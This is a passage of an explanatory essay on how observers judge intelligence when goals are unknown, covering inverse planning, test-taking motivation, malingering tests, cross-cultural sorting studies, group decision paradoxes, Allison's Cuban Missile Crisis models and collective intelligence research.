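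The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes easily. In one question from Kryven's version, a coffee and a sandwich cost $12 together, and the sandwich costs $10 more than the coffee. Many people first think the coffee costs $2, but it costs $1. In an experiment with about 30 people, those who scored higher on the test tended to search mazes more carefully (a correlation of −0.45 between score and τ).

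*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments on how people judge the intelligence of others. People used both plans and outcomes, and still judged plans when they could not see the outcome. The weight each person gave to plans and to outcomes correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection. Kryven and colleagues concluded that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise rely on outcomes. Relying on outcomes is sensible in those cases, because good planners usually get better results. However, a correlation between individuals can't show that someone who judges by outcomes would switch to judging plans if given more time.

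### Working out the goal

Outside the laboratory, no one tells observers what other people want, but observers readily assume goals. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described it as a story in which a big triangle bullied a smaller shape.

An influential theory of how people do this is inverse planning, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it efficiently. According to the theory, observers reverse this by asking which goal would make the actions they have seen a reasonable plan. In symbols,

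P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer estimates this by assuming that people act more or less efficiently. Someone running towards a station is probably trying to catch a train, because running there would make little sense for most other purposes. The maze model uses the same calculation but takes the goal as given and estimates how well the mouse plans.

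Even infants seem to make inferences of this kind. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed babies an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder to reach one of them. The babies then expected the agent to prefer that goal. This held in three experiments that varied the height, width or steepness of the path. An observer who did not assume the agent was efficient could have concluded instead that it was bad at saving effort.

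People judge someone's competence by assuming what that person's goals are, but they also infer the goals by assuming that the person is competent. For example, an observer who assumes that a driver circling the block is sensible will conclude that she isn't heading home.

Suppose a mouse reaches a junction with cheese on the left and water on the right. A competent mouse turns towards what it wants 95% of the time, and a careless one turns at random. The observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to want cheese or water, and equally likely to be competent or careless. The mouse then turns left.

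- If the observer knows that it wants cheese, the turn is evidence of competence, because a competent mouse was nearly twice as likely to make it (95% against 50%).
- If the observer knows that it is competent, the chance that it wants cheese rises from 50% to 95%.
- If the observer knows neither, the turn is no evidence of competence at all. Half of the competent mice want cheese and half want water, so competent mice turn left half the time, just as careless ones do.

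Watching for longer can help an observer judge competence. Ten left turns in a row are about 300 times as likely from a competent mouse as from a careless one, even if the observer doesn't know what the mouse wants. This works only because a careless mouse behaves at random. If the observer also allows for a perverse mouse, which reliably heads away from what it wants, ten left turns fit equally well with a competent mouse that wants cheese and a perverse one that wants water. A formal proof shows that this problem is general.

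### When nobody states the goal

The maze studies avoid this circularity by telling participants what the mouse wants. They can therefore show how people judge a search when they know its goal, but not which goal people would assume on their own or how often that assumption would be wrong.

Kryven's thesis mentions two ways a person's search of a maze could be open to other interpretations. Someone who visits every square, including those they could already see were empty, looks inattentive if the aim is to find the exit, but thorough if they are checking for hidden trapdoors. A person might also suspect that the experimenter is trying to trick them by putting the exit in the last place a good searcher would look. Their route would then look inefficient to anyone who thought the exit was equally likely to be anywhere.

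Kryven describes an experiment in which Pantelis and Feldman simulated creatures that competed for resources and reproduced, so that successive generations evolved. Human observers had to infer what the creatures were doing from their movements. They rated evolved creatures as more intelligent than unevolved ones, but evolved creatures also performed better on average. Once the analysis accounted for performance, having evolved only weakly predicted the ratings. Observers also saw more intelligence in creatures that kept to a consistent goal, copied their adversaries and avoided fights.

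People were better at inferring the mental states of the evolved creatures, which also seemed more intelligent. Kryven takes this to mean that seeing intelligence probably depends on being able to interpret behaviour as rational and work out its goal. If so, a creature that is very good at pursuing a goal the observer has not thought of could seem unintelligent. The experiment did not separate Kryven's explanation from the simpler one that evolved creatures behaved more sensibly and sensible behaviour is easier to understand.

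A more direct test would be to show the same film to two groups, telling one that the mouse wants a treat and the other that it is checking for trapdoors. The model predicts that if the mouse inspects every square of an empty room, the first group will rate its intelligence low and the second will rate it high. The maze experiments did not test this prediction, because the agent was always searching for a single hidden target.

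## Tests whose takers may not want a high score

Kryven told her raters what the mouse wanted. Someone marking an intelligence test usually doesn't know what the taker wanted, and assumes it was a high score. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, compares testing someone to giving them a game. The tester presumes that the object is to win, but the taker may adapt the game to their own goals. For example, a bored teenager may want to get out of the room, and a man claiming compensation for a head injury may want to look impaired.

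A test score measures ability only if the taker wants marks, understands what earns them and tries to get them. Testers have long known that they take effort for granted. Edward Thorndike, a pioneer of testing, wrote that in all measurements of this kind testers assume people try as hard as they can, although they rarely know how close anyone comes to their maximum.

### Paying people to try harder

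Rewarding people for a better score can show whether they were holding back. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of experiments that compared intelligence test scores with and without a material reward. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the rest. Large rewards raised scores by 1.63 standard deviations and small ones by 0.16. If these figures are right, many low scores are due as much to a lack of interest as to a lack of ability.

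The figures proved unreliable. Some of the largest effects came from a 1978 study by child psychologist Stephen Breuning, who reported that record albums, sports tickets and portable radios raised IQ scores. In 1987 the US National Institute of Mental Health found that Breuning had fabricated results in other research, and in December 2024 a journal retracted the 1978 study over concerns about its data. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and colleagues then reanalysed their data without Breuning's study and retracted their article.

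Warne (2025), in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, reports that the average effect falls from 0.64 to 0.47 without Breuning's data. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find strong effects, lowers it further to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells an online IQ test, so he has an interest in the answer, but the revised figures come from Duckworth and colleagues' own retraction notice.

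Newer experiments also point to a small effect. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported that paying adults raised their scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, with no sign that larger payments worked better. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* (2018), Gignac had already noted that only two of the 46 samples in the 2011 analysis consisted of adults. He also reported that 99 adult volunteers said they tried harder when they could earn money, but their scores did not significantly improve.

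In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) argued that effort has no effect on test scores. He gave adults a puzzle test about folded paper, then offered a random half of them £2 if they got at least one more answer right on a second version. Before the second test, everyone rated how hard they intended to try. The offer raised intended effort in experiments with 500 and 1,237 people, but Bates found no significant effect of effort on scores in either.

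This is weaker evidence than his conclusion suggests. In the larger experiment, the best estimate was that one standard deviation more effort raises a score by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 4 points on an IQ scale. The interval around that estimate ran from −0.07 to 0.62, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a gain of 9 points. The participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and many were probably trying already. In the smaller experiment, participants rated their effort on the first test at about 21 out of 25, before anyone offered them a bonus.

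Pupils who sit a test because their school tells them to may not try as hard as they could. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues tested whether US students rank low internationally partly because of how hard they try. They offered students at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai incentives to try hard on a test. The US students improved substantially with an incentive, while the Shanghai students, whose city ranks very high, did not. Gneezy and colleagues concluded that rankings based on tests with no consequences for the student may reflect motivation as well as ability.

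The Shanghai students may have been doing their best without an incentive, or they may have cared less about the one on offer. Danila Medvedev and colleagues reported in 2024 that money has a greater advantage over psychological incentives in Western, industrialised cultures than in others. If that explains the Shanghai result, those students too could have tried harder. Either way, the US students evidently could do better than their ordinary scores suggested.

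A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. An average gain of 2.4 points could mean that everyone gains 2.4 points, or that one person in ten gains 24 and the others gain nothing. Warne accepts that a bored person who answers at random to get the test over with will do very badly. He thinks that few people do this, and the evidence on adult volunteers supports him.

### Sorting objects in Liberia

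People who try hard can still lose marks if they misunderstand which answers earn them. In a sorting test, the tester lays out objects and asks which ones go together. Some psychologists treat sorting by category, such as putting all the foods in one pile, as evidence of abstract thinking. But someone who puts a needle with a shirt, because people use needles to make shirts, has also followed the instruction.

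In a well-known story from research among the Kpelle people of Liberia, a researcher asked a man to sort some objects. He kept pairing them by use, such as a knife with the orange it would cut, and said a wise man would do it this way. The researcher finally asked how a fool would do it, and the man sorted the objects into piles of foods, tools and so on. If the story is accurate, he could sort by category all along but thought it was the stupid answer.

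People who retell the story usually credit it to Joseph Glick, a psychologist who worked on the Kpelle research. It describes a single exchange, and the usual versions omit how many people the researchers asked and how many answered this way. The story is a good illustration of how a tester could mistake a different idea of the task for a lack of ability, but it is poor evidence of how often that happened.

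Cole and Scribner's *Culture and Thought* (1974) contains better evidence about how Kpelle people sorted objects. It describes a study in which Sylvia Scribner gave adults and children 25 familiar objects: hunting equipment, foods, cooking utensils, clothes and sewing things. She asked them to make groups of at least three objects that went together, and to repeat the task until they made the same groups twice in a row. She chose objects that people could group as easily by activity as by category, so she could see which kind of grouping they preferred without treating either as correct.

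High school students almost always grouped the objects by category. Adults with paid jobs and farmers from a village on a road mostly did too, although none had been to school or could read. Farmers from a village five hours from the nearest road used categories much less. So we can't conclude from the story about the fool that Kpelle adults without schooling generally thought sorting by category was foolish.

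Scribner also asked people to explain their groups. In the remote village, 70% gave reasons unrelated to the objects, such as "I like them this way". They may have taken the request as a question about their preferences, which had no wrong answer. They may also have struggled to put their reasons into words, or had no particular principle in mind. Their groupings alone do not show whether they could have sorted by category if Scribner had asked them to.

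The groupings were still of some use to the people who made them. In *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, Scribner (1974) reports that when people later had to remember the objects, every group of participants used its own way of organising them. A tester who counted only categories would have missed this.

The choice of materials also matters. Cole and Scribner describe a 1970 study of Mano rice farmers in Liberia, who had more trouble than schoolchildren finding a second way to sort cards showing triangles and squares. The researchers then gave farmers bowls of rice that differed in size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished. The farmers were about as good at finding new ways to sort the bowls as the schoolchildren were with the cards. Anyone who had seen only the card test would have underestimated the farmers, but the study cannot show how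 much of the difference was due to familiarity with rice, because the bowls were real objects and the cards were pictures.

Memory tests raise the same problem. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971), Cole, Gay and colleagues describe reading lists of 20 words to Kpelle participants, who remembered an average of 7 the first time and only 8.8 after hearing the list five times. Researchers had seen Americans improve more. Cole and colleagues contrast such results with an observation by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had heard that Swazi people in southern Africa had extraordinary memories. When Bartlett asked a Swazi boy to carry a message, the boy remembered it about as well as an English child would. But a cowherd recalled details of the previous year's cattle sales very accurately, although he had played little part in them.

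Cattle mattered greatly to the Swazi, so the cowherd may have been more interested in them than in an arbitrary message. Cole and colleagues point out that he may also have had practice at remembering this kind of detail, or a better vocabulary for it, and that Bartlett's observation does not distinguish between these explanations. In *Culture and Cognitive Development*, the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition draws from the anthropologist Franz Boas the general rule that nobody should compare peoples on an activity taken out of context without showing that it plays an equivalent role in their lives.

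### Scores too low to be guesses

Some people understand a test and want to fail it. For example, someone seeking compensation or trying to avoid a trial may pretend to have lost their memory. To check for this, clinicians can use a test with two possible answers to each question. They show the patient 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one, and ask which picture in each pair the patient has seen before.

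A patient who remembers nothing has to guess, and should get about 25 right. Scores vary by luck, but very low ones are rare. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is the number of ways to get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 right, divided by the number of possible sets of answers:

[C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.0033,

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 answers are right. This is about 1 in 300.

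| Right answers out of 50 | Chance of a score this low by guessing |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 10% |
| 18 or fewer | 3.2% |
| 15 or fewer | 0.33% |
| 10 or fewer | 0.001% |

Getting so many answers wrong takes knowledge. Suppose the patient recognises 20 of the pictures, deliberately picks the wrong one in those pairs and guesses in the other 30. She will get about 15 right. If she answered honestly, she would also get those 20 right, for a total of about 35. Scores of 15 and 35 are equally far from 25, the score expected from guessing throughout, and they suggest the same amount of knowledge used for opposite purposes. Alexander and Hutter's suggestion of ignoring the minus sign on an agent's score relies on the same symmetry.

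The inference depends on how the clinician designs the test. If the old picture is on the left or right at random, a patient who remembers nothing has a 50% chance of getting each question right, even if she always points left. But if the old picture is usually on the right, she would get a low score by always pointing left. General knowledge questions are also less suitable, because a common misconception can lead honest people to the same wrong answer again and again.

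A patient with a low score may have misunderstood the task rather than wanted to fail. She might have thought she was supposed to point to the new picture, in which case her score would still show that she remembered the old ones. The clinician can explain the task again and see whether her answers change.

A patient who is guessing has a 1 in 300 chance of scoring 15 or lower, so if a clinic tested 3,000 such people, about ten would score that low. This is different from the chance that a patient with such a low score was guessing. How suspicious the clinician should be also depends on how common pretence is among the clinic's patients and on the other evidence about this patient.

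A more careful patient can avoid detection by aiming for 25. If she remembers every picture but tosses a coin for each answer, her memory has no influence on her answers, so no analysis of them can distinguish her from someone who remembers nothing. If she instead gives exactly 25 right answers on purpose, doing so repeatedly may expose her. Someone guessing gets exactly 25 only 11% of the time, and would do so on three tests in a row about once in 700 attempts.

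Someone pretending to have memory problems can avoid scoring far below chance by giving fewer wrong answers. If she remembers everything and deliberately gets 30 of 50 two-choice questions wrong, she scores 20, and a person guessing would score 20 or lower about 10% of the time. Clinicians therefore also compare scores with those of patients who have genuine memory problems. Many of these tests are so easy that most such patients do far better than chance, so even a score of 30 can look suspicious. This comparison catches more people who are pretending, but it relies on the patient being similar to those in the comparison group, and someone with an unusually severe impairment may not be.

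### Tests that predict school grades

Intelligence tests predict how well people do at school, which seems to be good evidence that testers usually assume the right goal. Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples totalling 105,185 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and school grades, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of scores. Duckworth and colleagues accepted that IQ scores also predict years of education, health and performance at work. If most people answered at random or misunderstood the questions, their scores could hardly predict so much.

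This is a strong argument against dismissing the tests. Together with the small effects of payment on adult volunteers, it suggests that most people who take an intelligence test do want marks and have some idea how to get them. But a correlation across thousands of people can remain high even when that assumption is badly wrong for some of them. Suppose one person in twenty doesn't try, and this lowers their score by 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) but is unrelated to their grades. A correlation of 0.54 would fall only to about 0.50. The test would still predict grades almost as well for the group, although its scores would be 30 points too low for 5% of the people in it.

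Effort may also partly explain why scores predict grades. A pupil who doesn't care about marks may do badly both on the test and in class. The test would then predict her grades correctly, but a teacher who took both results as proof of low ability would be mistaken.

In the second part of their 2011 article, Duckworth and colleagues examined how much of what IQ scores predict is due to effort on the test. Trained observers watched 15-minute videos of 251 adolescent boys taking an intelligence test and rated how hard each boy was trying. IQ scores alone accounted for 40% of the variation in how well the boys did at school. When they removed the part of the scores linked to the traits behind effort, this fell to 31%. For employment in early adulthood it fell from 5% to 1.6%, and for criminal convictions from 3.2% to 0.5%. Intelligence remained a significant predictor of all these outcomes.

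Duckworth and colleagues retracted this study along with the rest of the article, but the problem with Breuning's data did not affect it, and they said that its results needed no correction. The study's main weakness is that a boy who finds the questions easy may look more motivated than one who is struggling. Bates makes this criticism of people's ratings of their own effort after a test, and it could apply to observers' ratings too. In that case, some of what Duckworth and colleagues attributed to motivation was ability. The study also included no girls.

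A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. Duckworth and colleagues point out that people need both ability and motivation to do very well, whereas a low score may mean they lack either. A teacher can't work out from a test's predictive validity which one a particular pupil lacks. The teacher can offer a reward, explain the task in another way or use more familiar materials, and test the pupil again. A large improvement, beyond what practice would explain, would show the first score was too low. If the score doesn't change, the pupil may lack the ability or may still not want a high score.

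## Groups whose members want different things

The members of a group may not share a goal, but observers usually give the group one. They say that a government wants security or that a company wants profit, and they judge it by how well it pursues that goal. If the members are pursuing different goals, the group can look stupid even though everyone in it is choosing well.

### Two prisoners, three voters and a fixed sum

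The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story about two suspects police question separately. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player wants as many points as possible for himself. Defecting earns him 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each. Their total of 2 is the lowest possible, since every other outcome totals 5 or 6. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, the pair scores 0 for the goal of a high total, but each player, given what the other did, scores 1 for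 the goal of earning points for himself.

Neither player has reasoned badly. The pair has four possible outcomes, but each player can choose only between two actions, and neither action guarantees 3 points each. Suppose they could first sign a contract that fines anyone who defects 3 points. Cooperating would then earn more than defecting whatever the other player did: 3 points rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −2 against a defector. The same two people, with the same goals and abilities, would both cooperate and reach the highest total.

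A group can also be inconsistent when all its members are consistent, as the French mathematician Condorcet found in the 18th century. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday:

- Ann prefers the beach to the city, and the city to the mountains.
- Ben prefers the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the beach.
- Carl prefers the mountains to the beach, and the beach to the city.

If they vote on two options at a time, the beach beats the city, the city beats the mountains and the mountains beat the beach, each time by two votes to one. No utility function fits these choices, because the beach would need a higher number than the city, the city than the mountains, and the mountains than the beach. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can get their own first choice.

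A person who chose like this would seem confused, and a travel agent could exploit such choices. The friends start with a booking for the beach. A majority will pay a small fee to switch to the mountains, a different majority will pay to switch to the city, and another will pay to switch back to the beach, so the friends pay three fees and end up with their original booking.

In the last case, two business partners divide £100. An observer who adds up the pounds has no reason to prefer one division to another, because the total is always the same. An observer who counts the first partner's pounds double would give her all the money. Someone else might think that an extra pound matters less to a person who already has a lot, and measure each partner's benefit by the square root of their share. The best division is then £50 each if both partners' benefits count equally, or £80 for the first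 partner and £20 for the second if the first partner's benefit counts double. Two observers can therefore do the sums correctly and still disagree about whether an 80–20 split is ideal or a mistake.

### When a group fails whatever the weights

An observer can turn the members' goals into a goal for the group by giving each member a positive weight and adding up:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

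Here x is an outcome, u₁(x) is its utility for the first member and w₁ is that member's weight. If another outcome, y, is better for every member, every term in the sum is larger for y, so W(y) is larger than W(x) whatever the weights. Economists call a change from x to y a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto.

Two prisoners who both defect fail as a pair under any positive weighting of their points, because they get one point each when cooperating would have given them three each. The weights still affect what the pair should have done. If the first prisoner's points are weighted 0.9 and the second's 0.1, the best outcome is for the first to defect while the second cooperates, which scores 4.5 against 3 for mutual cooperation. Mutual defection scores 1 and is no longer the worst outcome, because the pair scores 0.5 if the first cooperates while the second defects.

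If one member prefers x and another prefers y, the observer can rank either option first by giving enough weight to the member who prefers it. So there is no neutral answer to where the friends should go on holiday or how the partners should divide the money. However, the friends fail under any weighting if they pay three fees and end up with the same booking, and so do the partners if they throw away £10 that both would have liked to share.

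Adding up points is also only one way to combine people's goals. Suppose a pair must choose one of three outcomes: 10 points for the first member and none for the second, the reverse, or 4 points each. If an observer weights each member's points and the weights add up to 1, one of the unequal outcomes always scores at least 5, while 4 points each scores only 4. That observer will never choose the equal outcome, but someone who judges a group by its worst-off member always will.

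An observer who looks for Pareto improvements does not have to choose a goal for the group, but still has to know what each member wants and decide who the members are. Two shops in a price war may be in the prisoners' position, since both would earn more if neither cut its prices. But their customers are better off with the price war, so an observer who counts the customers as members cannot call it a failure for everyone.

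Groups can look illogical even when their members all want the same thing. Suppose three judges want to reach the correct verdict, and the law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The first judge thinks both are true. The second thinks the contract was valid but he did not break it, and the third thinks he broke its terms but it was not valid. A majority thinks the contract was valid and a majority thinks he broke it, yet a majority finds him not liable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who studied this discursive dilemma, proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can always give consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, treats all members alike and settles each question by applying the same rule to their opinions on that question alone. The court can avoid contradicting itself by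 voting only on the two premises, which would make the defendant liable, or only on the verdict, which would not.

### One blockade, three explanations

In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) observed that most analysts explain such decisions by treating a country as one rational person. They reason that if a nation did something, it must have had a goal that the action served well.

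He compared them to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and cannot see who is moving the pieces. The viewer assumes that one player is trying to win. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces according to a fixed routine, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over every move. A rook's move might lose a knight for no gain, but leave the rook as the main guard of the palace on its side of the board. That would be a blunder for a player trying to win, but it could be a success for whoever controls the rook.

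Allison explained the blockade in three ways. The first treats the United States as a single actor that compared six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. A blockade showed determination without starting a war, used American naval superiority and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

The second explanation concerns the routines of government organisations. Kennedy at first preferred a limited air strike on the missile sites. The Air Force, which drew up the details, planned an attack of about 500 flights that would also hit airports and artillery, and said it could not guarantee that a smaller strike would destroy every missile. Its planners had ruled out the smaller strike because they classed the missiles as mobile. In the second week of the crisis, after the blockade had begun, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six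 days, and they put the limited strike back on the list of options.

Allison's final explanation is about bargaining among Kennedy's advisers. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara feared nuclear war and argued for a blockade. Robert Kennedy did not want his brother to order a surprise air strike like the attack on Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the President's speechwriter, sided with them. The President trusted these three advisers most, and Allison thought he cared more about who supported the air strike than about how strongly they argued for it.

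These explanations can all be partly true, and Allison thought the best account would draw on all three. But they lead to different judgements of how intelligent the decision was. The blockade looks sensible as the choice of one actor who believed that a limited strike would not work. That belief was wrong, though, and others in the same government corrected it within a fortnight.

It can be hard even to say what a government knows. On 12 September, an agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on the road. The report reached Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) headquarters on 21 September, two days after the heads of American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles to Cuba. If the government knew whatever any of its agents knew, this conclusion was foolish. Allison thought it was reasonable given the information that had reached those officials.

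Officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba on 4 October, but no plane completed it until 14 October. The delay looks absurd to an observer who assumes that the government wanted to find any missiles as quickly as possible. According to Allison, the State Department worried about the diplomatic consequences of losing a plane and pressed for safer methods such as drones. The Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly, as part of a much older dispute over who controlled these flights. Eventually, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes.

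Whether the nine-day delay was a failure for both the Air Force and the CIA depends on what each wanted. If each would rather have let the other fly on 5 October than wait until the 14th, both failed by their own standards. If either cared more about control than about losing nine days, the observer has to decide how much weight to give that preference. Allison called the delay a failure in one sense, but also a nearly inevitable result of giving overlapping jobs to ambitious organisations.

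Treating a government as one person can also make an ordinary failure look sinister. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American naval commander there had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. His fleet stayed in the harbour. Allison wrote that the single-actor model "demands confusion or conspiracy", meaning that either the Americans were incompetent or they wanted the attack to happen. Allison's own explanation was that the Navy was following its usual routine, so it did on 7 December what it had done on 6 December.

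Allison described parts of his reconstruction of the crisis as speculative or tentative, and he relied heavily on participants' recollections. He later turned the work into a book, *Essence of Decision*. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the book's 1999 revised edition neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. But even if Allison was wrong about why Kennedy chose the blockade, an observer who sees only a government's actions cannot assume that they result from one set of goals.

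### Groups that work on a set task

Experimenters can avoid having to infer a group's goal by assigning the group a goal themselves. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have a general ability like the one intelligence tests measure in individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and groups might show the same pattern.

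In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a long text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others (an average correlation of 0.28), and a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence, or c. It predicted how well each group later played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while the average intelligence of the members did not.

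A second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor. In the two studies together, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). The members' motivation did not predict how well a group did.

The experimenters decided what counted as success on each task. For typing, they counted the words and subtracted errors and omissions. The shopping trip was most like the earlier conflicts, since each member had things to buy but the group shared one car. The experimenters added up the members' scores with equal weight, so a group that put one person's shopping first because she needed it most could have lost marks. The studies therefore measured how well groups do what someone asks of them. A group that scores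 highly might still be bad at agreeing on what to do when its members have more at stake, as the Air Force and the CIA did.

Other researchers have questioned whether c exists at all. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the findings and argued that the evidence was not yet sufficient. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. When Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups, they found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on other tasks. That is half the correlation with draughts in the first study, so c accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance instead of 27%. An observer who knows a group's c can therefore say little about how it will do on a particular new task. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*,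 analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups and found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

Groups also complicate judgements about individuals, because people achieve many of their goals with others' help. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But rulers get their way largely because millions of people accept their authority. McCarthy's definition avoids the conclusion about Stalin by counting only the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Patel contrasts rulers with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Trevithick did badly if his goal was to get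 rich, but his work served British industry very well.

### Ranking intelligence and coherence

For a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested how people's judgements of something's intelligence relate to judgements of how consistently it pursues its goals. He recruited 14 people who had PhDs or were studying for them, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions.

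Five people ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and a different six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew his hypothesis. He told the first group to consider each entry's capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entry used it. He asked the second group how well they could explain each entry's behaviour as an attempt to maximise a single fixed utility function. He also phrased this question in other ways, including how far the entry was from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour.

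Within each category, the entries the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. Machine-learning models ranked much lower for coherence than living creatures at the same level of intelligence. Comparisons between categories are harder to interpret, because at least one person ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence, reasoning that organisations consist of humans.

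Sohl-Dickstein took the results as evidence against the common assumption that a very intelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently. He called the survey a pilot because it had only a few respondents, who all knew him and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and he suspected that they had understood the question differently.

He also suggested that intelligent behaviour might seem incoherent because people find it harder to understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but have aims that a human observer does not recognise. Large organisations could seem incoherent for the same reason. An observer who knows only a company's public mission may think its departments are undermining one another, while an employee knows what each is trying to do. In Allison's account, the quarrel over spy flights looks much less chaotic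 once the reader knows what the Air Force and the CIA wanted.

A system can become less coherent without becoming less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction directed at the goal. If a small firm has a capability of 10 and directs 90% of it at its goal, its effectiveness is 9. A large company with a capability of 100 that directs only 30% of it at the same goal is less coherent, but its effectiveness is 30.

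### Reading a group's goal from its results

The management theorist Stafford Beer offered a simple way to find a group's goal: "the purpose of a system is what it does". Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends the maxim and advises people who want to understand an institution to start by assuming that it was designed to produce exactly the results it does. The advice can be useful when an organisation's leaders excuse bad results by repeating their good intentions.

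In 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One of his examples was a cancer hospital that tries to cure as many patients as it can but cures only two-thirds of them, because cancer is hard to cure. The maxim implies that the hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients. He suggested that people who like the maxim try saying "no system has ever failed at its purpose" instead.

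This objection matters for judgements of intelligence because if an observer assumes that a group's goal is whatever it achieved, every group achieves its goal perfectly. The hospital would be equally competent whether it cured 90% of its patients or 10%. The two prisoners would also succeed completely, since their goal would be to get one point each.

Many readers defended the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), and Scott Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, an observer should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering, but said that the task may be hard, or that several groups may be working toward different goals.

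He proposed judging a supposed purpose by whether it predicts what the system will do. Someone who thinks the hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible will expect it to adopt a cheap and easy treatment that raises its cure rate, while someone who thinks it wants to cure exactly two-thirds will expect it to refuse the treatment or bring the rate back down. The same test works for the prisoners. They would turn down the contract that fines defectors if their purpose were to get one point each, but both will sign it if each wants as many points as possible.

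Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would give up its bad effects if it could keep the good ones. A hospital, for example, would gladly stop losing patients. Scott Alexander liked the test but saw a problem with applying it to groups. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. Its board, junior staff and donors might welcome the change while the chief executive opposed it, so the test would have no single answer for the charity.

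He made a similar point about homelessness in San Francisco. As he understood it, some groups there try to build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does what it says it does, but their efforts partly cancel out, so homelessness lasts longer. An observer who treats them as one system might conclude that its purpose is to keep people homeless, which neither side wants.

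## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

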